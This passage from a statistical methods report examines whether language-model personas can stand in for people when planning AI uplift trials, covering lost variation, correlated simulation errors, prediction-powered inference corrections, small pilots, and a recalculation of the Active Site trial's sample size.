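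For a misuse study, the inflated ratio is the most troubling of these errors, because it far exceeds the fivefold rise that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a safety concern. With 100 personas in each arm of the hard task, there is a 78% chance that at least one succeeds with AI and none succeeds without it. The ratio would then be infinite, which would raise a false alarm about a new capability. With 100 real people in each arm, the chance of this result is about 0.1%.

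Spread matters more on harder tasks. In the threshold model, a small change in σ affects the success rate (t − μ)/σ times as much as an equal change in μ. That factor is zero for the medium task, where the threshold is exactly at the average, 1.5 for the hard task, and 3.1 for a task that one person in a thousand can do. *On the importance of changes in weather variability for changes in extremes* (2013) describes a similar result by Katz and Brown, that the more extreme the weather event, the more a change in variability matters relative to a change in the average.

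#### The right base rate for the wrong reasons

Personas can match the human base rate and still vary too little. Suppose they vary half as much in skill as people, but are also 0.75 human standard deviations more skilled on average, because the model can't keep its own knowledge out of their answers. Without AI, these two errors cancel out on the hard task, and 6.6% of personas succeed, the same share as people. With AI, 31% of personas succeed, compared with 15.7% of people.

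A team that checked only the base rate would see no reason to distrust this simulation. The team would recruit about 50 people per arm when it needed 245, and its trial would have about 31% power. Checking the base rate on a second, easier task would expose the problem, because the same personas would succeed 93% of the time on a task that half of real people complete.

### Several tasks per person

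Uplift trials often give each participant several tasks, which reduces the influence of luck. If a person attempts m tasks, the variance of their average score is

(s² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where s² is the variance of a single score and ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same person. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* derives this formula and shows that ρ equals the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people.

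Suppose lasting differences between people account for 0.3 of a total variance of 1, and chance and differences between tasks account for the other 0.7. With five tasks, the variance of a person's average is 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44. If personas have half the between-person standard deviation, the 0.3 falls to 0.075 and the variance of the average falls to 0.215. A team that planned its trial with this figure would recruit about half the people it needs, and the trial would have 62% power instead of 90%.

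An ordinary check of the SD ratio could easily miss this loss of variation. The variance of a single simulated score is 0.075 from lasting differences between people plus 0.7 from luck, or 0.775 in total, which gives an SD ratio of 0.88. That ratio looks acceptable even though the variance from lasting differences has shrunk by three-quarters. Averaging over several tasks makes the loss easier to see because it removes much of the luck.

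The missing variation would also lead the team to use more tasks and fewer people. Going from five tasks to 20 would in reality reduce the necessary sample by 24%, but the simulation would predict a 49% reduction. *Power Contours* explains that repeated testing brings no benefit when each person's scores hardly vary compared with the differences between people. In all the psychology and neuroscience methods it examined, each person's scores varied considerably more than that, so extra trials were useful. A team can learn whether the same is true of laboratory tasks only by giving several of them to the same real people.

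Simulated scores can also be too strongly correlated, as simulated opinions often are. If the total variance were correct but the correlation between tasks were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the variance of a five-task average would be 0.68 instead of 0.44, and the team would recruit about 55% more people than necessary. A team that knows its personas are unrealistic therefore can't fix the plan just by adding participants, because it may not know whether the planned sample is too small or too large.

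### The best participants

In a group of 100 people drawn from a normal distribution, the best score averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 15, that is about 88. The best of 100 personas with the same mean would average about 69 with an SD ratio of 0.5, and about 59 with a ratio of 0.24.

Running more personas does little to make up for the missing high scores. If simulated scores have half the standard deviation of human scores, the team would need roughly two million personas to expect the best one to match the best of 100 people. Even that figure assumes that simulated scores follow a normal distribution far into the upper tail.

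Suppose a misuse study measures how many people reach a skill level that 1% reach without AI. If AI raises everyone's skill by half a standard deviation, 3.4% reach it. If personas have the same average skill and gain as people but half the spread, about 1.6 per million reach it without AI and 130 per million with it. A team that ran 1,000 personas in each arm would have an 88% chance of seeing none reach that level even in the AI arm. The team might conclude that the risk was negligible, although AI had more than tripled the number of real people capable of the task.

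### If skill is not normally distributed

The figures for thresholds and extremes depend on a normal distribution, but the relationship between the SD ratio and the sample size for test scores holds without one if the trial is reasonably large.

Many skills may have a long upper tail, with most people clustered near the bottom and a few far ahead. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of skill is normal, has this shape. If the standard deviation of log skill is 1, about 1.8% of people are more than three standard deviations above the mean on the raw scale, compared with 0.13% in a normal distribution. *Fat tails and the need to disclose distribution parameters of qEEG databases* gives a figure of 14%, but that is the share of raw values above 3, and the standard deviation of the raw values is about 2.2, not 1. According to the paper, estimates of the spread also converge slowly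 when a distribution has such a tail, so even a human pilot may misjudge the spread.

Here is the hard task again, with half the spread and the same gain of half a standard deviation.

| Distribution of skill | Real people | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.6% to 15.7% (ratio 2.4) | 0.13% to 2.2% (ratio 17) |
| Lognormal | 6.6% to 10.9% (ratio 1.6) | 2.3% to 4.9% (ratio 2.2) |

The errors are in the same direction in both cases but much smaller with the long tail. The ratio of 17 therefore comes from both missing variation and the assumption of a normal distribution, so a team should not use it to correct a simulation. But the long tail makes the loss of exceptional people worse, because the best of 100 people would typically be nearly five standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.5.

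Novices may also fall into distinct skill groups. If 6.6% are naturally good at a task and everyone else is equally bad at it, a modest amount of help from AI might not bring anyone else over the threshold for success, and the uplift would then be zero. If a simulation moved everyone's skill halfway towards the average, the skilled novices could fall below the threshold too, and nobody would succeed in either arm.

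### A thousand personas from one model

A thousand people who make independent mistakes give a precise average because many of the mistakes cancel out. A thousand personas played by one model share that model's mistakes, which don't. The formula for several tasks per person applies here as well. If k answers have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of only 0.04, 100 personas are worth 20 independent ones, 1,000 are worth 24, and no number is worth more than 25.

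Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the danger with a question to which 40% of people, but 60% of simulated respondents, would say yes. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 40%, but by about 18 answers it has narrowed around 60% and excludes the true figure. They propose testing the simulation on similar questions with known human answers to find the largest number of simulated answers for which the intervals are still reliable. They use that number to estimate how many human respondents the model is worth.

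Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o did best on opinion questions, where its simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people. On maths questions for middle-school pupils, every model's answers were about as informative as those from 20 people or fewer. The maths result is more relevant to uplift trials because the simulation had to predict how many people would answer correctly.

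In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a different measure and more recent models. They count a model as worth r people if its predictions are, on average, as accurate as those from a random sample of r people. Across 961 questions from older surveys, the 16 models were worth between 6 and 23 people each. On 250 poll questions from after the models' training, they were worth between 7 and 49. Most of the models estimated percentages directly, and simulating a panel of 16 personas was not consistently better.

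Some of the predictions behind these averages are very poor. The best model beat 23 people on three questions out of four, but the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. A team planning a single trial cannot tell beforehand whether its base rate is one of the questions the model predicts badly.

If 10% of 1,000 personas succeed at a task, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 12%. If the simulation is only as informative as a sample of 23 people, a more realistic range is about 3% to 28%. This range is also only a rough guide, because the model's error is fixed and repeating the simulation won't average it out. A simulation as good as the best one on the older surveys would therefore be a poor substitute for a pilot with 60 to 100 real people.

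Combining several models helps little because they make many of the same mistakes. The 16 models that Bang and colleagues tested were together as informative as 25 people, barely more than the best model alone. They would have been as informative as 207 people if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

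#### Errors that cancel between the arms

Shared errors do less harm when the aim is to compare two groups. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested whether disagreement between six simulators could identify unreliable predictions, using 60 survey questions in 12 countries. Disagreement was higher for an unreliable prediction than for a reliable one 87% of the time for differences between groups, compared with 71% for the answers of a single group. An error that all the simulators share doesn't show up as disagreement, but if it affects both groups equally, it disappears when one result is subtracted from the other.

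That is encouraging for predicting uplift on a test score, but the error no longer cancels when there is a pass mark. Suppose that personas have the right spread but are one standard deviation too skilled, with or without AI. On the hard task, their success rates are 31% without AI and 50% with it, compared with true rates of 6.6% and 15.7%. The difference rises from 9 percentage points to 19, while the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.6.

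### Recalculating the Active Site plan

The Active Site trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Judging by the numbers, the reason seems to be a mistake other than underestimated variation. The table applies the designers' method, a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, to several sets of success rates for the three core tasks.

| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | People per arm |
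|---|---|---|---|
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 118 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 281 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 388 |
| Actual base rate, designers' odds ratio | 6.6% | 17.1% | 160 |
| Actual base rate, pooled estimate of the ratio | 6.6% | 8.7% | about 2,700 |

Planning with the combined forecast would have made the trial about 60% larger, but still too small to reliably detect the assumed effect at the observed base rate. A poor forecast can still lead to a large enough trial. The virologists were furthest from the true base rate, but their forecast would have led to the largest trial of the four plans because they expected AI to help less than the designers did, and smaller effects require larger samples.

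The last row uses the ratio of 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks after the trial. If the true ratio is close to that, no affordable trial with the same success criterion could have detected the effect. The team would have had to choose easier tasks or an outcome based on intermediate steps.

The standard deviation of an outcome with only two values is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This gives 0.39 for the designers' assumed base rate and 0.25 for the actual one, so the control arm varied less than they expected. If AI had still raised success by the 21.6 points they hoped for, about 51 people per arm would have been enough. But at the lower base rate, their odds ratio of 2.9 corresponds to a gain of only about 10.5 points.

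This also explains why Tavernier and Giraudeau's findings on yes-or-no outcomes are more reassuring than the Active Site experience. When they simulated realistic errors in the control arm's success rate, no trial planned for 80% power fell below 60%. They kept the difference between the arms fixed in percentage points, which protects a trial's power against a low base rate. A trial loses this protection if its effect shrinks with the base rate.

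The threshold model supports the same conclusion. A success rate of 18.8% puts the threshold 0.89 standard deviations above average skill, whereas 6.6% puts it at 1.51. The designers therefore underestimated the difficulty of the whole sequence by about 0.6 standard deviations. To make the same error by misjudging only the spread of skill, they would have had to assume that novices varied 1.7 times as much as they really did. Personas with the right average skill but too little variation would have produced the opposite error, a base rate close to zero.

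The designers' guess about how success at one task relates to success at another was not the main problem either. Even with no correlation between tasks, the success rates they assumed for each task imply that 13% would finish, about twice the actual figure.

Missing variation would have mattered if the predicted success rates for each task had been right. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who assembled the DNA and produced the virus had completed the whole sequence. In the control arm, about 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. A simulation with those rates but no lasting differences in skill between participants would predict that about 2% did both. The actual figure was 6.6%, because the same people tended to succeed at both tasks.

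A team can prepare for such mistakes by calculating the sample size for a range of base rates, spreads and correlations instead of a single guess. *This human study did not involve human subjects* suggests that language models could help generate datasets that challenge researchers' expectations, for example by varying how strongly the outcomes are related. The team chooses the values and uses the model to help write the simulation and suggest awkward cases, so this doesn't depend on the model giving accurate estimates of novices' skill.

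Tavernier and Giraudeau also discuss recalculating the sample size partway through a trial, using the first participants' results. This replaces the guess with real data, but it works only if those results arrive before recruitment ends. At Active Site, the researchers assigned all 153 participants to their arms in a single batch, and the outcome took eight weeks to measure.

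## Can a small human sample check or correct the simulated one?

Stanford University (2025) lists running pilot studies and estimating sample sizes among the jobs simulated people could do cheaply. A team that relies on personas alone for these jobs cannot tell when they are wrong. With a few dozen real participants, the team could test whether the personas are accurate enough to use, or use the real answers to correct the simulated ones.

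### Validation and correction

*This human study did not involve human subjects* describes two approaches. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a simulation matches people in one setting, then rely on its uncorrected answers in a related setting. In statistical calibration, they measure the model's error against human answers to the question being studied, then remove that error from the final estimate.

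Validation requires strong assumptions, which the paper takes from work by Ludwig and colleagues. The scenarios must not appear in the model's training data, or its accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy on other scenarios. Its errors must also leave the quantity of interest unchanged, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee. Suppose the true success rates in the bicycle trial are 20% without AI and 30% with it, and the personas match the real outcome for 90 people out of 100 in each arm. If the ten errors in the control arm all turn failures into successes, and the ten in the AI arm do the reverse, the simulated rates are 30% without AI and 20% with it, which reverses the effect.

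A team would need human results from the trial it is planning to check the second assumption, and with those results it would hardly need the simulation. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) concludes that success on some tasks is not enough evidence to expect success on related ones.

Validation works better when researchers can list all the tasks they care about, because they can then test a random sample of those tasks on people and use the model's accuracy on the sample to estimate its accuracy on the rest. This could work for a bank of 200 short biology questions, but an eight-week laboratory protocol is a single task. Huang and colleagues' method for deciding how many simulated answers to trust also needs many similar questions with known human results. For 95% confidence, the simulated intervals can miss the human result on at most 2.5% of those questions. If the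 known results came from the 16 uplift trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed, a single miss would exceed that limit.

Statistical calibration can work with a biased model, but only if the real and simulated participants come from the same population, the model wasn't trained on the human answers used for the correction, and there are enough of those answers. In a misuse study with student participants, calibration can correct for differences between the personas and the students, but not between the students and attackers.

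### How the correction works

The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Suppose a team wants to know how novices would score, on average, on a practical test marked out of 100. It simulates 10,000 novices, who average 62. It also gives the test to 50 real novices, who average 49, and simulates the same 50 people from their questionnaires. Those simulations average 61, so the model overrates people by 12 points. The corrected estimate is 62 − 12 = 50. In general,

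estimate = average of many simulated answers + average of (human − simulated) over a few people.

The same sum can be written as 49 + (62 − 61). The estimate starts from the human average, 49, and the simulation raises it by only one point, because the simulated scores suggest that the 50 recruits were slightly weaker than novices in general.

If the model predicts individuals badly, even this small adjustment may be mostly noise. An improved version, PPI++, therefore multiplies it by a weight λ. Let σ_Y be the standard deviation of the human answers, σ_F that of the simulated ones, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and its simulation. With n people and unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is

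(σ_Y² + λ²σ_F² − 2λρσ_Yσ_F) / n.

This is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F, which leaves σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. The human answers alone would give σ_Y²/n, so n people with the simulation are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

people without it.

| Correlation ρ | 100 people are worth | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 104 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 110 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 196 | 96% |

In this formula, ρ is a correlation across people answering the same question, so the 0.85 from the survey experiments, which is a correlation of effects across experiments, should not be used for it. The digital twins described earlier had correlations of about 0.2 with their real counterparts, which gives a gain of 4%. The best of the European personas reached 0.28, for a gain of 9%, and simulations from demographic facts alone averaged 0.03, for a gain of 0.1%.

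#### Narrow simulations

The SD ratio does not appear in the formula for the gain, because the weight λ rescales the simulated answers. In the earlier example with Asha and Ben, the simulation that was too narrow had an SD ratio of 0.28, but its correlation with the real answers was 0.99, so each person would be worth 50. The simulation that had the right spread but gave the answers to the wrong people had a correlation of zero and would add nothing.

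*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) limits λ to between 0 and 1, as is usual. But the narrow simulation needs a λ of 3.5, and with the limit in place, each person is worth 1.9 instead of 50. A team with narrow personas should lift the limit or multiply the simulated answers by a fixed number beforehand.

None of this measures how much people differ. To match the human spread, the team must multiply the simulated answers by σ_Y/σ_F, which requires σ_Y, the number it wanted to learn. Once a pilot provides an estimate of σ_Y, the team can put it directly into the sample size formula.

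It could instead apply PPI to the spread, by averaging squared distances from the mean instead of scores. But if the scores follow a normal distribution and have correlation ρ, the correlation between the squared distances is only ρ². A correlation of 0.5 between scores becomes 0.25, and the gain falls from 33% to 7%. With ρ = 0.2, the gain is less than 0.2%.

### What researchers have gained in practice

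In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of correction on one question about diet and two about economics and politics. They simulated the respondents in four ways, using fairly small language models, and corrected the results with 100 human answers.

| How they simulated people | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample |
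|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56% | 4% | 4% |
| Personas based on past answers | 51% | 5% | 7% |
| Model fine-tuned on earlier rounds of the survey | 35% | 3% | 2% |
| Model fine-tuned on other surveys | 86% | 3% | 1% |

The uncorrected simulations were worse than some crude guesses, such as picking an answer at random or reusing what people ate the day before, which had an average error of 24%. The plain average of the 100 human answers would have been unbiased even without the simulation, so the last column shows what the simulation added, which was at most the equivalent of seven extra people on average.

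The largest gain for a single question was 14%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. That question was about diet, and the personas drew on what the same people had eaten on another day. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the simulation full weight instead of tuning λ, every method did worse than the human answers alone, losing 32% to 43% of the effective sample. The correction can also fail for part of a sample. For one fine-tuned model, it reduced error in six of the seven groups they examined but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% among women.

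They also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting it, since the same answers can't serve both purposes. The error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning and the rest to correction. A team with only a few dozen participants should probably not use any of them for fine-tuning.

Much larger samples don't produce larger gains. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) treat human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as potentially informative. They combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, adding the simulated decisions was equivalent to increasing the number of human decisions from 10,000 to at most 11,275.

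#### Where to spend human answers

Ye and Yoganarasimhan used simulations to decide how many people should answer each question in a survey. If questions cost the same and matter equally, the number of people answering each one should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after correction, so a question with four times the remaining variance gets twice as many people. To predict this variance for new questions, they trained a model on past questions that both people and language models had answered.

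Tests of the approach covered 68 behavioural questions and 133 questions from a US election survey. With the same number of people per question, PPI++ reduced the mean squared error by 3.6% for the behavioural questions and 1.5% for the election questions. Reallocating people between questions as well increased the reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%. The best weight for the simulation was zero for 26 of the behavioural questions and 40 of the election questions.

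Since the simulated answers removed so little variance overall, most of the benefit from reallocation probably came from assigning more people to questions where human answers vary a lot. Survey statisticians have done this since the 1930s, without simulated respondents. Reallocation also requires an archive of past results, which nobody yet has for uplift trials.

#### Corrections within a trial

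A randomised trial compares the averages of two arms, so a team can correct each one separately. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka propose using predictions this way, as extra measurements within an experiment rather than replacements for people. The model may predict people working without AI better than people working with it, so its predictions can be weighted differently in each arm. Each arm also needs its own human data, because a pilot of the control arm can't measure the model's errors in the AI arm.

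*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) includes a budgeting example with invented data. At $5 per person and one cent per prediction, $5,000 buys answers from 1,000 people, or from 970 people plus two predictions each for 7,500 simulated people. The second option gives an estimate as precise as one from about 1,900 people alone. But the invented predictions correlate with the outcomes at 0.64 in one arm and 0.77 in the other, far higher than any correlation in the surveys described here.

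A short test before the trial might work better than a simulation. Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that PPI++ is equivalent to a regression method that survey statisticians already used in the 1970s, so anything that predicts the outcome can take the simulation's place. In the European study, the simple regression on the persona facts would have given a gain of 24%, compared with 9% for the best language model. In the Active Site trial, a reasoning test predicted success at growing cells, and a team can adjust for such a score without simulating participants.

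### When only ten or twenty people take part

The formula n/(1 − ρ²) assumes that the team knows the best weight. In practice, it has to estimate the weight from the same few people, and a poor estimate adds error. Van Loon and Kanopka's introduction tells users that any positive correlation helps, but Mani and colleagues show that this is untrue in small samples. If the answers follow a normal distribution, PPI++ beats the human answers alone only when ρ is greater than

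1 / √(n − 2).

The table applies their formula for the exact variance to pilots of different sizes.

| People in the pilot | Lowest useful correlation | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 9.3 people | 11.3 people |
| 20 | 0.24 | 19.7 people | 24.5 people |
| 60 | 0.13 | 61.4 people | 77.8 people |
| 100 | 0.10 | 103 people | 131 people |

With a realistic correlation of 0.2, adding the simulation to a pilot of 10 or 20 people makes the estimate slightly worse. The usual uncertainty calculation doesn't account for this, because it treats the estimated weight given to the simulation as exact. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time with 20 human-checked cases. Splitting the sample, so that each half sets the weight for the other, avoids this problem but raises the lowest useful correlation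 to 0.35 for 20 people and 0.58 for 10.

The problem is worse when the success rate is near 5%, because a pilot of 20 people then has about a 36% chance of no successes. If nobody succeeds, the human outcomes don't vary, so the estimated correlation is undefined, the weight is zero, and PPI++ returns an estimate of 0%. Giving the simulation full weight instead can produce a negative success rate. If 30% of all personas succeed, but 35% of those based on the 20 participants do, the corrected rate is 0 + 30 − 35, or −5%.

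Personas that are too competent also limit the correlation. If 5% of people succeed but 50% of their simulated counterparts do, ρ can't exceed 0.23, even if every person who succeeds has a counterpart who also succeeds. This limits the gain to at most 6%, however many people take part. Asking the model for each person's probability of success would avoid this limit, but the model would still have to distinguish the few novices who succeed from the rest.

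#### A small pilot as a check

Ten or twenty people can still show that a forecast is badly wrong. The Active Site designers assumed that 58.5% of the control arm would assemble the DNA, and about 18% did. If they had first tried that task on 20 novices without AI, and had agreed to revise the plan if seven or fewer succeeded, they would have had a 98% chance of revising it at the true rate, and only a 3% chance if their assumption had been right.

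A pilot of this size is much less useful for confirming a forecast. Even if a simulation predicts 5% and one person in 20 succeeds, the true rate could reasonably lie anywhere between 1% and 24%. The pilot also estimates the spread of scores imprecisely. With 20 people and normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 24% lower to 46% higher than the pilot's. The required sample size depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the trial might need 0.6 to 2.1 times the number of people calculated from the pilot.

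### Fixing the settings in advance

A team that dislikes a simulation's forecast can try another model or prompt. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* shows how much this can matter, using 252 combinations of model, prompt and other settings to simulate 85 people's answers to two psychological scales.

Among the real people, the two scales had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate combination of settings, which used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed this to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00. The correlation between people's real and simulated scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 on one scale and from −0.29 to 0.22 on the other. Settings that did well on one measure often did badly on another, so no combination was best overall.

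Part of this variation comes from the small sample. When the study split its 85 people into two halves, one half predicted the other's correlation about as badly as a typical simulation did. But the settings also mattered in a larger test, which repeated one of Argyle and colleagues' studies with 500 respondents and 66 combinations of settings. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across those combinations. It was 0.72 in the original study.

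Choosing the best settings with a small human sample can make the results worse. The study used half of the 85 people to pick the combination of settings that came closest to the correlation between the scales. Its error was 0.003 in that half and 0.381 in the other. With the 500 respondents, the chosen settings performed much more consistently, scoring 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second.

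The danger is greater with a pilot of 20. If a team tried 252 simulations that were unrelated to one another and to the participants' results, the best would typically show a correlation of about 0.6 and appear to raise the effective sample by more than half. Real settings resemble one another, so the best would usually show a weaker correlation, but its apparent gain could still be entirely due to chance.

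PPI protects against a bad simulation, but not against picking the simulation settings that best fit the people used for the correction. The study recommends writing down the purpose of the simulation, the human data for comparison and the standard the simulation has to meet before generating any simulated answers. If the team wants to compare settings, it should do so on one group of people and test the best settings on another. Twenty participants are too few for both.

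### A worked sequence for one trial

Suppose a team is planning a harder version of the bicycle trial, in which novices must replace a broken spoke and straighten the wheel. The team wants a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The results below are invented.

The team first runs personas through the instructions and questionnaires and fixes the faults it agrees are real. It can change the prompts and models as often as it likes at this stage because it is looking for problems in the text, not numerical estimates.

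Once the materials are final, the team chooses one model version, one set of prompts and one set of personas, and records their predictions. The personas succeed 45% of the time without AI, while the same model's direct forecast of that rate is 15%. The team also records a predicted standard deviation of 1.1 for the score, from 0 to 10, that measures how many steps of the repair people complete. It decides in advance to ignore any predicted base rate outside the pilot's 95% interval.

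The team then gives the task to 60 real novices without AI. A few more people try it with the AI model to test the logins and conversation recording. The team doesn't try to estimate uplift from the pilot, because even with 60 people in each arm, the difference between success rates of 12% and 24% would have a standard error of 7 points, more than half the 12-point effect.

Seven of the 60 participants succeed, or 12%, with an interval from 6% to 22%. The interval excludes the personas' 45% but includes the direct forecast of 15%, though the team has no reason to prefer that forecast to the human result. The standard deviation of the participants' step scores is 2.6, so the personas' SD ratio is 0.42. If the correlation between people and their simulations were 0.2, PPI++ would raise the effective sample size only from 60 to 61, so the team leaves the simulated answers out of its estimates.

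The pilot still leaves a wide range of possible sample sizes.

| Base rate used for planning | Rate if AI doubles it | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (personas) | 90% | 20 |
| 22% (top of the pilot's interval) | 44% | 95 |
| 12% (pilot result) | 24% | 215 |
| 6% (bottom of the interval) | 12% | 475 |

Recruiting 475 people per arm would be safe, but it might more than double the cost unnecessarily. The team would need a smaller margin of extra participants if it used the step score as its main outcome. With a pilot of 60 people, the score's true standard deviation is unlikely to be more than 22% above the pilot estimate, so recruiting about 50% more participants would allow for that.

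#### Adjusting the size during the trial

An adaptive design lets researchers change a running trial according to rules they set beforehand. The team could plan for 215 people per arm, reserve money for up to 475, and check the success rate once 215 people in total have finished. It would look only at the rate across arms combined, to avoid being influenced by how well AI seems to be doing.

Suppose 28 of the 215 have succeeded, or 13%. If AI doubles the success rate, the combined rate is 1.5 times the base rate, so the base rate is about 8.7% and the trial needs roughly 315 people per arm to detect the doubling. If AI has no effect, the base rate is 13%, and about 195 per arm would be enough. The team can't tell from the combined rate which is true, so it should plan for the larger number.

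The team could also compare the arms partway through and stop early if the difference is already clear. Testing twice at the usual 5% threshold raises the chance of a false alarm to about 8%, so the team would need a threshold of about 2.9% for each test to keep the overall chance at 5%.

An eight-week laboratory trial would produce results too late for this. The team could instead recruit participants in two successive groups and use the first group's results to set the size of the second. It would have to keep the same AI model available for both, or the second group would be testing a different product.
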